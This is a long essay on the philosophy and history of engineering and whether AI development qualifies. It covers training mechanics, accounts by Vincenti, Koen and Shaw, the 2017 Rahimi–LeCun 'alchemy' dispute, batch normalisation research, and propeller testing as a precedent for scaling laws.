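# Is AI development engineering, and what would engineering norms require of it?

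## What makes a practice engineering

Engineering is the practice of designing, building and operating things that change the world around us to meet a recognised need. *What Engineers Know* (Pitt, 2001) takes this definition from G. F. C. Rogers and widens it slightly. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program gets its behaviour from data, and it produced the chatbots, image generators and coding agents that most people now mean by AI. People disagree about whether building these systems is engineering. Critics call it a craft, meaning skilled work that relies on experience and trial, without a general account of why the methods work. In 2017 a researcher accepting a prize compared it to alchemy.

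Whether AI development is engineering matters because societies expect engineers whose products can harm people to leave safety margins, follow standards, investigate failures and submit to certification. These expectations seem to presuppose that the engineer knows a good deal about the product. If AI developers lack that knowledge, either it is too early to apply the norms to them or the norms require less knowledge than people suppose.

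### How a neural network gets its behaviour

An ordinary computer program does what its author wrote. If a payroll program pays overtime at the wrong rate, a programmer can find the line with the wrong rate and correct it. A neural network has no such line, because its output comes from a long series of arithmetic operations. The computer multiplies the input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats these steps on the results, layer after layer. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights or more. Developers write the fairly short code that lays out the arithmetic, but they do not write the weights.

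The weights come out of a training run, a process that sets them by repeated small adjustments on data. The computer starts with random weights, so the first outputs are noise. It then takes a scrap of text from the training data, covers the next word, and computes from the network a probability for every word that might come next. A formula scores the result. This score is the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and it measures how wrong the predictions are. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the network gave to the word that really came next:

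loss = −ln *p*

A network that gave the right word a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of about 0.7. One that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. Calculus then yields, for every weight, the slope of the loss: whether a slight increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The computer moves each weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

and goes on to the next scrap of text, over a very large body of writing. The factor η, which fixes the size of each adjustment, is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses before or during training. Other hyperparameters fix the number of layers or how many examples go into one adjustment. If η is too large the loss jumps about or blows up, and if it is too small the run wastes months of computing. Developers settle such choices largely by experience and by small trial runs. Later rounds train the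 same network on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, which is how a text predictor becomes an assistant, but the mechanism stays the same.

A developer who dislikes something the model does has to change the data, the scoring or the settings, train it further, and test the result, because she cannot just delete the behaviour. The change may also disturb other behaviour. Researchers can sometimes find and alter the weights behind a particular behaviour, but they have nothing like a readable listing of the program. This part of the charge that AI development is a craft accurately describes the technology. Whether it disqualifies the work as engineering depends on what engineering is, and engineers and philosophers have given at least four answers.

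### Four accounts and their tests

The most familiar answer is that engineering is applied science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* summarises a careful version of this view that the philosopher Mario Bunge developed in the 1960s. Bunge held that technology is about action, but that its basis in theory separates it from the arts and crafts. He distinguished two kinds of theory. Substantive theories concern the thing acted on and are mostly applications of science, as when a bridge designer uses the theory of how beams bend. Operative theories concern the action itself. They arise in applied research but use the methods of science, including idealised models and predictions that researchers check against data and revise.

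The test here is whether there is a theory, and machine learning does badly on the substantive side. The calculus of training is sound theory about how to lower a loss, but it doesn't predict what the finished network will do when someone asks it for medical advice. The field has something on the operative side, since developers fit formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's loss from its size, data or computing power. A strict reader of Bunge would still side with the critics.

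His test, though, excludes a great deal that stood up. Builders put up the pyramids and the Roman roads without science, and Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, took such cases as a reason to reject the "applied science" label altogether. Vincenti had run one of the first large supersonic wind tunnels in the United States, and knew from the work, as Corn (2026), in *Walter G. Vincenti*, puts it in a memorial, that engineers produced new knowledge of a different kind from the scientists'. His 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* argues that technology is "an autonomous body of knowledge" which interacts with science without being a branch of it. He sorted the knowledge that designers use into six kinds:

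- fundamental design concepts, which Schmidt (2008), writing for structural engineers, explains as the principle on which a device operates and the configuration that people normally give it
- criteria and specifications, the quantitative objectives for a device
- theoretical tools
- quantitative data
- practical considerations
- "design instrumentalities", roughly the judgement and ways of thinking that designers bring to the job

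A Victorian railway bridge illustrates his point. To cross the Menai Strait in Wales, Robert Stephenson proposed running trains through two box beams of riveted wrought-iron plate, each with an unsupported span of 450 feet. Nobody had data on how such thin-walled metal structures behaved under load, so Stephenson's team measured it. Designers of all-metal aircraft later found the results useful.

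Vincenti also had first-hand experience of theory misleading a designer. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes tests his group ran on triangular wings just after the Second World War. A new theory implied that a wing with its thickest line well forward would have low drag at supersonic speed. The group built two wings, one with the thickest line 20 per cent of the way back and one with it at 50 per cent, and found that the forward one had more drag. The theory treated air as frictionless, so the group looked for where friction was acting. They coated the models with a mixture that was mostly glycerin, ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes, and dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck where the coating was still wet because the airflow had been smooth. Flow was smooth over about three quarters of the 50 per cent wing, but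 only a quarter of the forward one. The forward shape had reduced the pressure drag but disturbed the airflow, which increased the friction. The mathematics was sound, but only measurement could show that the theory was not yet a tool anyone could design with.

On this account, a field should be judged by whether it has reliable design data. Pitt adds that engineers record their solutions in reference works that others can use wherever the same conditions hold. He defends this "cookbook engineering" against outsiders' scorn because stress tables keep working when physicists change their theories. Trial and error is acceptable by this standard if somebody plans the trials and records the results. American propeller researchers worked this way, and developers who predict large training runs from small ones arguably do too. But the data that AI developers can rely on is mostly about loss. No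 comparable tables relate a choice of training data to, say, the rate at which a model deceives its user. The charge that AI development is a craft is therefore partly right, specifically on the matters that bear on safety. Vincenti's list may also be a little unfair to a young field, since *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (2025) argues that knowledge of methods fits none of his six kinds, and methods are much of what a machine-learning team knows.

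The engineer Billy Vaughn Koen's definition requires even less. The encyclopedia entry *Engineering Method*, which is based on his 2003 book, defines the method as using heuristics to bring about "the best change in a poorly understood situation" with the available resources. A heuristic is anything that helps towards a solution but may fail and can't be conclusively justified. Koen counts equations as heuristics, along with advice such as "allocate resources to the weak link". The state of the art for a kind of project is the set of heuristics appropriate to it at a given time. This leads to a Rule of Judgment, which is to evaluate an engineer against the best practice at the time she made the design. A failure alone does not prove her at fault, because some risk of failure is always present.

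The objection that AI development is a craft seems to fail entirely against Koen's account. He thinks all engineers use rules of thumb that they cannot finally justify. But his entry denies that engineers try random solutions and throw away the failures. They make thousands of design decisions a day with very few failures, because they usually modify something that already works, and "make small changes in the state-of-the-art" is itself one of the heuristics. A company strains that rule when it trains a model with many times the computing power of its predecessor, expecting new abilities without knowing which. Koen's test also requires a shared state of the art, but the leading AI companies keep much of their training practice to themselves. An outsider applying the Rule of Judgment to one of them would have trouble finding out what best practice was.

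The last account defines engineering by duty, and knowledge enters it only indirectly. Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in her lecture slides (*Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*) that people associate the word "engineering" with a level of assurance that protects public health, safety and welfare. On this view, engineering requires someone to answer for failure. In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, who put their names to designs and can lose the licence. The people who train AI models need no such licence, and no individual signs for a model as a structural engineer signs for a bridge. The craft charge therefore succeeds again, this time because no individual answers for the models, and even a perfect understanding of them would not by itself change that.

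The complaint that AI developers find out what works by trial therefore matters little except to people who think engineering is applied science. The complaint that developers cannot promise how their products will behave is much more serious, because the lack of design data and the lack of anyone accountable are both relevant to it.

### From craft to engineering: bridges and software

Unlike these accounts, which treat engineering as something a field either has or lacks, Shaw's 1990 model describes how a field develops into engineering. It begins as craft, where talented people work by intuition and pass on what they know informally. As demand grows, commercial production follows, with trained workers, set procedures and attention to cost. This stage depends on techniques of production and management (InfoQ 2015, reporting a talk by Shaw). Problems in commercial practice then stimulate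 science, which in turn informs practice, and the field becomes an engineering discipline, in which ordinary people can do what once required exceptional talent. For Shaw, the marks of such a discipline include reference materials that make experience available to others and the ability to predict a product's properties by analysing its design.

Bridges are her worked example. Roman builders advanced "via failure and repair" and did not use mathematics to determine the size or shape of a bridge, and their construction methods lasted into the nineteenth century. Commercial builders wanted longer spans and lighter structures, had new materials such as cast iron, and worked from rules of thumb about proportions. In her timeline, good theories of forces and materials existed by 1700, tables of material properties by 1750, formal analysis of a whole bridge by 1850 and a systematic theory by 1950.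 Pennsylvania's transport department now requires designers to use its own automated design software for simple bridges with spans from 18 to 200 feet.

Theory does not necessarily bring safety. Shaw's slides include the Dee Bridge disaster of 1847, in which a cast-iron railway bridge, also by Stephenson, collapsed under a train. By then the basic theories were well over a century old and the tables almost a century old. The danger came when builders knew enough to be ambitious and had trains to carry, but did not yet routinely analyze the whole structure. Machine learning, whose products are in mass use while its science is still partial, looks more like that middle stage than like Roman craft. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows whether a systematic theory of neural networks is coming.

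Software is the closer precedent, and a less encouraging one. The name "software engineering" spread from a conference that the NATO Science Committee sponsored at Garmisch in October 1968. Naur and Randell (1969) edited its report, *Software Engineering*. By some accounts, Margaret Hamilton had coined the phrase a few years earlier. Software at the time was late, over budget and short of its specifications, and the organisers wanted a name for the discipline that would fix this. Shaw calls the name "aspiration, not description". Production methods improved from the 1970s on, but *Software's Chronic Crisis* (1994) reported that programmers still took it for granted that everything they produced would have defects. More than twenty years later, Shaw was still asking "But is it 'Engineering' yet?", next to a list that included Toyota's $1.6 billion payout over unexpected acceleration and a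 Japanese X-ray satellite lost to a faulty update.

The attempt to make software a licensed profession ran into a different difficulty, which was that few people took the exam. According to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), Texas became the first US state to license software engineers in 1998. For some years candidates could qualify on experience alone, but after 2006 they had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. A dedicated software exam followed in 2013. NCEES, the council that sets the licensing exams, reported that 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings, and decided in February 2018 to discontinue it after the April 2019 sitting. (The 81 appears to leave out the last two sittings; 19 people had registered for April 2018.) In April 2017, 15 people took the software exam for the first time, compared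 with 317 for chemical engineering.

Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, gave a practical reason for the end of the software exam, which need not mean that the field was too immature to examine. He said it is hard to get people to take the test if the state boards do not regulate the profession. Programmers could do almost any job without the licence. Miller also mentioned that the council had earlier dropped its aeronautical exam, which people do not treat as evidence that aircraft design is a craft rather than engineering. Regulators certify the aircraft, so the public can be protected even if individual engineers are not licensed. Outside a few safety-critical uses, software often had neither product certification nor licensed practitioners.

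### The four norms

Someone has to demand a norm before it does any work, and the four accounts do not all demand the same ones.

A safety margin is the distance between what a system is allowed to bear or do and the point at which it is expected to fail or become dangerous. A lift's "8 persons" plate, for example, states a load far below the one that would break the ropes. Engineers often express the margin as a ratio, so a rope that breaks at 1,000 kilograms and carries a limit of 200 has a safety factor of 5. The need for margins follows most directly from Koen's account, because engineers leave margins when they understand a situation poorly. On Vincenti's account, engineers must also measure the breaking point, since they can't establish a margin without knowing it. The duty to the public also supports margins, because passengers did not agree to bear the consequences of the designer's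 errors. The applied-science account does not address margins, and a perfect theory would if anything let the designer reduce them.

A standard is an agreed written specification for how to build, test or manage something. Any plug bought in a country fits any socket there because the makers of both follow the same document. Vincenti and Pitt see a standard as design knowledge in its most portable form, while Koen sees it as a written part of the state of the art. Both accounts give engineers reason to want standards and to expect them to change. Professions also want standards so that they can judge negligence.

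Failure analysis is a systematic inquiry into why something failed, so that the failure is not repeated. For example, investigators trace a kitchen fire to one component in a tumble dryer, and the manufacturer recalls the model. All four accounts of engineering call for such inquiry, because engineers need it to correct theories against the facts, record the point of failure in data tables, prune heuristics, and give the public the explanation it is owed. Roman builders also learned from collapses, but engineering adds the inquiry and the published finding, so that builders who never saw the collapse can learn from it. This norm requires the least prior understanding, because the inquiry itself produces some.

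Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product or process meets stated requirements. For example, an officially approved garage checks a car's brakes and lights once a year and issues a certificate. Only the account of engineering as a profession with public duties strictly requires certification, since an official's signature doesn't make a theory truer or a data table more accurate. But certification depends on the other norms, because a certifier can't assess something when nobody can state the requirements. The garage can pass or fail a car because somebody has already stated how well the brakes must work.

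### The argument from specification

Mao and Hong (2025), both researchers at Huawei, start from that difficulty in *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, a recent version of the craft charge. They argue that AI falls outside engineering as people have understood it. An engineer designs an ordinary artefact according to chosen rules and builds it to a specification, so its behaviour can be predicted from the rules. Quality here means meeting the specification.

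Mao and Hong grant that ordinary products vary, and put their point in statistical terms. They write the output as *y* = *f*(*x*, ξ), where *x* is the input and ξ stands for chance. A conventional product has an expected output for each input, and the gap between the actual and expected output is a well-behaved random variable that an engineer can bound and check by sampling. But for most real inputs to an AI model, nobody can say beforehand what the expected output is. For example, a request for advice on mending a lamp has no single correct reply. Without an expected output, there is no gap to measure and no basis for assumptions about how the gap is distributed. Mao and Hong conclude that AI's behaviour "cannot be fully specified in advance". In their view, scaling laws do not solve this problem, because they describe the model's performance without explaining how its behaviour corresponds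 to the real problems people bring to it.

The argument is partly right, but it depends on a stricter standard for specifications than engineers usually apply. Many specifications leave the exact output open and set limits on it. For example, a bridge must not sag more than a set amount, and an assistant must not give out instructions for making nerve gas. Testing a limit requires only a judge who can tell a pass from a fail. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, then with 95 per cent confidence the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, whatever the distribution of outputs. Three thousand clean trials therefore support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand. A specification also does not have to exist before the engineering starts, because working out what to specify is part of the job and sometimes the hardest part. In Vincenti's description of aircraft design, as Pitt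 reports it, the first step is to turn a "usually ill-defined" military or commercial requirement into a concrete technical problem.

Sampling also has limits. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and even that rate may be too high for the gravest harms. The trials must also resemble actual use. People bring new requests to a chatbot every day, some of them designed to make it fail, and last month's tests are weak evidence of how often it will fail on these. Mao and Hong concede that a user may be able to set up local rules for predicting and judging a model's behaviour. That comes close to what engineers call an operating domain, the stated conditions within which a system is designed and approved to work. Their objection looks answerable for a network that reads one kind of sensor on one kind of runway, but it is still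 strong for a general-purpose model that anyone may ask anything.

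## The 2017 dispute over whether machine learning is alchemy

Mao and Hong object that nobody can say in advance what an AI model should output. The best-known version of the charge that AI development is a craft is instead that people who use its training methods do not know why they work. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, made this charge in December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main annual conference, in a speech he wrote with Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley. They were accepting the Test of Time award for an old paper on random features, a way to approximate a computationally demanding family of statistical methods with less computation.

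### What the speech asked for

"Machine learning has become alchemy," Rahimi told the conference. He meant this partly as a compliment. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reported that he credited the alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, and his own field with programs that beat human Go players and recognise speech. But alchemists believed they could turn base metals into gold, and the Scientific Revolution had to dismantle 2,000 years of their theories. Rahimi was worried because researchers were building systems that govern health care and could influence elections, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy".

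The following week, Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that the two men's call for rigour was mainly a call for "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". Some listeners had taken it as a demand for more mathematics. The two men wanted researchers to work like experimental physicists, who run controlled experiments to explain complicated systems. They complained that empirical work in machine learning had come to mean beating a benchmark (a standard test with a published score) or trying things until something worked. They did not want the field to slow down, but they thought "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort.

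Hutson (2018), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, a report for *Science*, distinguished the alchemy problem from two others that people often confuse with it. One is reproducibility, where researchers cannot repeat each other's results. The other is the black-box problem, where nobody can explain how a particular trained model reached its answer. Rahimi's two technical examples both concern the training process.

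### Why gradient descent stalled

One example used a network about as simple as a network can be. It had two layers of weights, which we can write as the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂, and no nonlinear function between them, so for an input *x* the output was just *W*₂*W*₁*x*. The correct output was *Ax*, where *A* is a fixed matrix. Training had to solve

minimise over *W*₁ and *W*₂: E‖*W*₂*W*₁*x* − *Ax*‖²

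where E means the average over random inputs. If the middle layer is wide enough, a perfect answer exists, because any pair of matrices whose product is *A* brings the loss to zero. Yet when gradient descent (the downhill procedure that moves each weight against its slope) ran on this problem, the loss fell quickly at first and then barely moved. Someone watching the curve would probably conclude that training had finished, or that it was stuck in a local minimum, a hollow from which every small step leads up. In fact it was at no local minimum.

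The trouble lies in *A*, which was badly conditioned. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its condition number is the ratio between the largest stretch and the smallest. Here the ratio was 10²⁰. To see why this matters, take the easiest case, in which the inputs are uncorrelated and the two layers start out lined up with the directions that *A* stretches. The problem then splits into a separate small problem for each direction. In a direction that *A* stretches by *s*, the network has one weight from each layer, *u* and *v*, and contributes (*uv* − *s*)² to the loss. The slope for *u* is 2(*uv* − *s*)*v*. If *s* is small, then near the solution both *v* and the remaining gap are small, so the slope is a product of two small numbers. With *u* and *v* equal and *a* standing for their product, small downhill steps give

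d*a*/d*t* = 4*a*(*s* − *a*)

where *t* is the number of steps times the step size η. Solving this, the time *a* needs to go from 1 per cent of its target to 99 per cent is about 2.3/*s*. With η at 0.1, a direction with *s* = 1 takes some 23 steps, one with *s* = 0.001 takes 23,000, and one with *s* = 0.00001 takes 2.3 million. Raising η doesn't rescue the slow directions, because once it passes 0.5 the steps overshoot in the direction where *s* = 1. The loss is therefore still going down, but too slowly for anyone to notice. Methods that also use the curvature of the loss can take longer steps where the slope is shallow, and so avoid much of the stall.

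A colleague told the speakers that a condition number of 10²⁰ seemed high, which is fair, since double-precision arithmetic carries only about 16 significant digits. Recht reported that 10⁵ gave similar behaviour. One could also object that the leftover error hardly matters. A direction with *s* = 0.001 adds at most about a millionth to the loss if its weights start small, and leaving such directions unlearned may even help when they are mostly noise. Recht made a related point in his addendum. Practitioners adjust their network designs until gradient descent can fit them, so an optimiser that lowers the training error faster can do worse on new data. The network and the training procedure ought to be separate choices, but in practice nobody can safely change one without changing the other. He called this a leaky abstraction, and leaky abstractions "the bane of good engineering".

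The speech also included three anecdotes about training that went wrong after a trivial software change. Two held up, and showed that adding numbers in a different order could send gradient descent to a very different solution. The third, about a change in rounding, turned out to be an ordinary bug. The new procedure rounded one optimiser setting from 0.999 to 1, an invalid value that made the program divide by zero. Telling this bug from real instability took a small failure analysis, which a colleague did only after the speech.

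### Batch normalisation and its explanation

Rahimi's other example was batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015 and which soon became a default part of most networks. During training a network handles examples in batches. For each quantity *z* passing between layers, the method computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the batch, and replaces *z* with

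γ(*z* − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are two further numbers that training adjusts. Networks with these layers train faster and more reliably. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation was "internal covariate shift". When the weights in an early layer change, the later layers start to receive inputs with a different distribution, so each layer is chasing a moving target. Normalisation, on this account, holds the target still. Rahimi objected that nobody had shown this. He had also meant to say how well the method works, but according to the addendum he left the sentence out through stage panic, so the passage may have sounded more dismissive than the written text.

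Within six months, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT had run the sort of experiment he was asking for. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) compares three versions of a standard image-recognition network: plain, with batch normalisation, and with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise's mean and spread changed at every training step, which restored the instability that batch normalisation supposedly removes. If the method worked by removing that instability, as the accepted explanation held, the noisy version should have lost its advantage. But the noisy version trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the plain one, although its layers received less stable inputs than the plain network's did. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

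The mean and spread of the inputs are arguably a crude measure of shift, so the group also tried a definition closer to what training does. They measured shift as the difference between the slope for a layer's weights before and after all the earlier layers had updated. Networks with batch normalisation again had as much shift as the others, or more. In a 25-layer linear network, the plain version had almost no shift, while the normalised version trained far better even though its two slopes were nearly uncorrelated.

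Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother, so that the slope at one point remains a good guide a little further on and training can safely take bigger steps. They measured how much the slope changed along the direction of each training step and found that it differed nearly a hundredfold between networks with and without the method, especially early in training. They also proved a version of the claim for a simplified case. Their evidence against the earlier explanation is stronger than their evidence for smoothness, because the noise experiment directly changed the supposed cause, whereas much of the case for smoothness is that it appears wherever training goes well.

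The wrong explanation could also have misled designers. Someone who believed that batch normalisation worked by reducing covariate shift would have looked for a successor among methods that keep the inputs stable, and would have ruled out the alternatives the MIT group tried. These normalised by other measures of size and did about as well as batch normalisation, even though they let the inputs shift more than they do in a plain network. By then the original paper had more than 6,000 citations, and the experiment that undermined its explanation needed only a standard network and dataset of small images.

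Others shared Rahimi's doubts. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) credits Lipton and Steinhardt with the same objection and accepts the MIT result as strong evidence against covariate shift. Their paper, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), recalls that Drew McDermott scolded AI researchers in 1976 for abandoning self-discipline, and that similar complaints recurred in each of the next three decades. Researchers made these complaints both when AI was doing badly and when it was doing well, so the complaints alone are little help in predicting whether the technology will work.

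### LeCun's reply

The next day Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. Theorists prefer simple phenomena, he said, and study complicated ones only once they matter in practice. He compared blaming the field for its missing theory to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He also thought this attitude had done harm before. By his account, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. They moved to methods with proofs, which he likened to looking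 for lost car keys under the street light because that is where one can see.

Much of LeCun's post does not address the argument of Rahimi and Recht, who had asked for experiments and had not told anyone to give up a method that works. His list of inventions is broadly right as history, and Stephenson's tubular bridge would fit on it. But the list shows only that a device can be useful before anyone understands it, not how safe people were in the meantime. A bad telescope blurs an image, but steamboat boilers exploded and killed passengers for decades while thermodynamics was still unfinished. Rahimi was worried about systems whose failures hurt people, and LeCun's post does not mention health care or elections.

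The story of the abandoned neural networks is a better argument, at least against requiring researchers to have a theory before they pursue a method. It is a much weaker argument against requiring evidence that the method works before people rely on it. A laboratory can work for years on a method that nobody understands without using it to run a hospital ward, and most of the engineering norms apply when the product leaves the laboratory.

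Rahimi replied within hours, in a softer tone, that the rigour he wanted was "simple experiments, simple theorems". According to Synced, LeCun liked simple theorems too but doubted that neural networks would have many, for the same reason that nobody has a general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity or for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. He may be right, but simple experiments would still be a reasonable request. Aircraft designers have no such formula either, and they manage with wind tunnels and approximations whose limits they know, as Vincenti's group did when a frictionless theory misled them about wings.

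The following May, LeCun gave *Science* a shorter answer: "It's not alchemy, it's engineering. Engineering is messy" (quoted in the blog Awesome Capital, 2018). The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That’s Not a Bad Thing* recounts a later talk in which he called the field an engineering science that invents new artefacts. Koen would accept the messiness. Vincenti would accept the independence from theory but would still want to see the design data.

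### Better tests without better theory

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, discussed the car keys analogy in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He agreed with LeCun that someone with a practical goal should not refuse a method just because it lacks a theory. But he thought someone who wants to understand the terrain does well to start where the light is good and work outwards. Rahimi's linear network is one such starting point. Nobody would use it in practice, but it is simple enough for the stall to be explained exactly. Barak added that when he teaches cryptography, he often compares the field before Shannon, Diffie and Hellman to alchemy. He did not develop the comparison, but it is awkward for LeCun. A cipher may have gone unbroken only because no good codebreaker has tried to break it, and chatbots also have users who are trying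 to break them.

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, thought LeCun was partly arguing against things Rahimi had not said. In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, he accepted methods with little or no theory behind them but objected to sloppy evaluation of those methods. Getting a new idea to work usually means running it many times with different settings, and researchers then report the run that looks best. Statisticians call this problem multiple testing. If each of 20 useless variations has a 5 per cent chance of looking like an improvement by luck, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. A paper that reports only that variation gives little evidence of a real improvement, even if every number in it is correct.

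Huszár also demanded that people not resist theory once it exists. He had found theoretical faults in two published methods, and both times people answered that the method did well on real problems. He replied that it is still a problem if a method works for reasons other than the ones its inventors gave, and batch normalisation soon became an example.

In 2018 Rahimi and colleagues turned the speech into proposals in a short position paper for ICLR, another of the field's large conferences. They thought that experimental rigour had not kept pace with the flow of results, that this had sometimes slowed progress, and that researchers' incentives were part of the cause. Bownds (2018), who quotes the *Science* article, gives two of Rahimi's remedies. An ablation study removes the parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. If a new program has a new layer, data set and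 step-size schedule, the study may show that the schedule alone accounts for the gain. Sliced analysis breaks a single score down by kind of case, to see whether an improvement in one area makes results worse in another. A program that reads 95 per cent of 1,000 scans correctly could be right on 98 per cent of the 900 from one hospital and only 68 per cent of the 100 from another.

Neither remedy requires any theory, and both cost little compared with building a large model. Ablation shows the developer which parts matter, which is close to what propeller researchers learned by varying one dimension at a time. Sliced analysis is more useful to the public because it shows where the product is likely to fail, and a hospital of the second kind could use it to decide not to buy. In the passage that Awesome Capital reproduces, Recht wanted adventurous research, but he also wanted methodical research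 because people who want to build reliable systems need to know where the failure points are.

### How much anyone understands in 2026

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known recent description of the problem in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but the mechanisms that emerge inside the model are hard to predict or to explain afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want AI development halted, use much the same image.

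Amodei may overstate the case when he calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Builders have always used timber, whose grain nobody designed. They grade each piece and keep its load well below what it could probably bear. But timber grading works because pieces of one species behave alike and graders know which properties to look for. A new frontier model is more like a new species, and its developers are still finding out what to measure.

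For the state of the theory, the fullest source is Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They are optimists, as the title suggests, which makes their concessions worth noting. Developers still train networks with methods found "largely through trial and error", theory plays little part in daily practice, and the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". Against this they set five bodies of work which, they think, point to a coming theory:

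- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Rahimi's linear network is one of this family, and Andrew Saxe and colleagues had shown in 2014, three years before the speech, that such networks learn the strongly stretched directions first.
- Networks become easier to analyse if one imagines the layers to be infinitely wide. Depending on how the designer scales the output, the weights either hardly move during training or reorganise themselves around patterns in the data.
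- Simple formulas fit some large-scale measurements, scaling laws among them.
- Researchers can separate out the effects of some hyperparameters, so developers have to guess less when they move from a small model to a large one.
- Different networks, trained in different ways, tend to arrive at similar internal representations.

They also argue that training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because anything is hidden. Researchers can record every weight and gradient at every step. This weakens the comparison with alchemy, since alchemists could not see atoms and AI developers are far better off in this respect.

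Simon and colleagues answer the main objections. Some critics complain that decades of effort have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that major sciences also took decades. This is a reason for patience, but it does not show that the theory is near. Other critics object that solvable networks are primitive next to a language model. Simon and colleagues concede that progressing from one to the other will take considerable time, and offer theories of separate pieces in the meantime. Others say that AI will explain itself before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that expert humans will probably stay involved, and that safety requires some human oversight, for which people need a theory they can understand.

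For an engineer, the most important objection to such theories is that they work at the wrong level, since people care about what a model does and not how its weights move. The paper concedes much of this. It compares the study of networks to physics, biology and psychology, and places its own programme with physics but a model's capabilities, personality and goals with psychology. The programme also favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over strict bounds on the worst case. Averages can help a developer decide how to use a computing budget. But the theory could achieve its aims without settling whether a model is safe to release, because that decision usually depends on rare events, just as a bridge's design depends on the strongest wind rather than the typical one.

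*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) separates three kinds of rigour that the 2017 dispute conflated. Conceptual rigour means having clear terms, epistemic rigour means having established scientific knowledge, and operational rigour means building systems that reliably meet a set standard. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks AI has advanced mostly through operational rigour. In aeronautics, testing rests on well-understood theory, whereas in AI, he writes, operational rigour "is not derived from prior understanding; it substitutes for it". His history of the field gives LeCun some support, because the older symbolic programs, which followed explicit rules that a person could trace, were far easier to understand but performed poorly outside carefully constrained settings.

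Medicine also gets reliable results from treatments that doctors only partly understand, and nobody calls it alchemy. Nguyen argues that explanation can go further in medicine, because a biologist can usually place a question at some level, such as the cell or the molecule. With a network, it is often unclear whether behaviour comes from single neurons, the training procedure or the data. His observation about testing seems more important for safety. Practical and ethical limits stop doctors from repeatedly adjusting a treatment against the same test, but AI developers do this all the time, and a score that has become a target is no longer an independent check. Networks also learn shortcuts. In a well-known study, image classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, so they would have scored well on a test made up of pasture scenes.

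Nguyen's priorities change for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on their designers' values or for the benefit of humanity. He thinks systems can keep becoming more capable through work on benchmarks alone, but preventing a powerful system from causing a catastrophe requires knowing whether it will keep to its intended objectives outside its training conditions. The field has less of this kind of knowledge than any other. Engineers who lack it can still restrict what a system may do and where it may operate, just as they set a pressure limit for a boiler they cannot fully analyse.

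## Predicting large training runs from small ones

A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it trains small models first and extrapolates from them. Aircraft designers did much the same with propellers a century ago, when they could not yet predict a propeller's performance from theory. This similarity is probably the strongest argument that AI development is already engineering.

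### The propeller tests

William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 model propellers at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926 (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*). They used a small wind tunnel on campus, under a $4,000 contract with NACA, the US government aeronautics committee that preceded NASA. Vincenti later used the tests as his case study of parameter variation, which means testing a device over a planned range of designs and conditions to get usable design data where theory is missing.

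A propeller blade is a twisted wing. The twist sets the pitch, which is the distance the propeller would move forward in one turn if it cut through air as a screw cuts through wood. Durand (1918), in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, describes the first 48 models, which covered every combination of five features:

- a pitch of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the diameter
- a pitch that stayed the same along the blade, or one that varied from hub to tip
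- a mean blade width of 15 or 20 per cent of the radius
- a nearly straight outline, or a curved and tapering one
- a flat driving face, or a cambered (curved) one

The models were 36 inches across and shaped by hand from sugar pine. Durand and Lesley kept the wind roughly steady, mostly at about 30 or 40 miles an hour, and ran each model at a series of rotation speeds. They measured its thrust and its torque, the twisting force needed to turn it.

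To carry the results over to full size, Durand used a ratio that has no units:

*V*/(*nd*)

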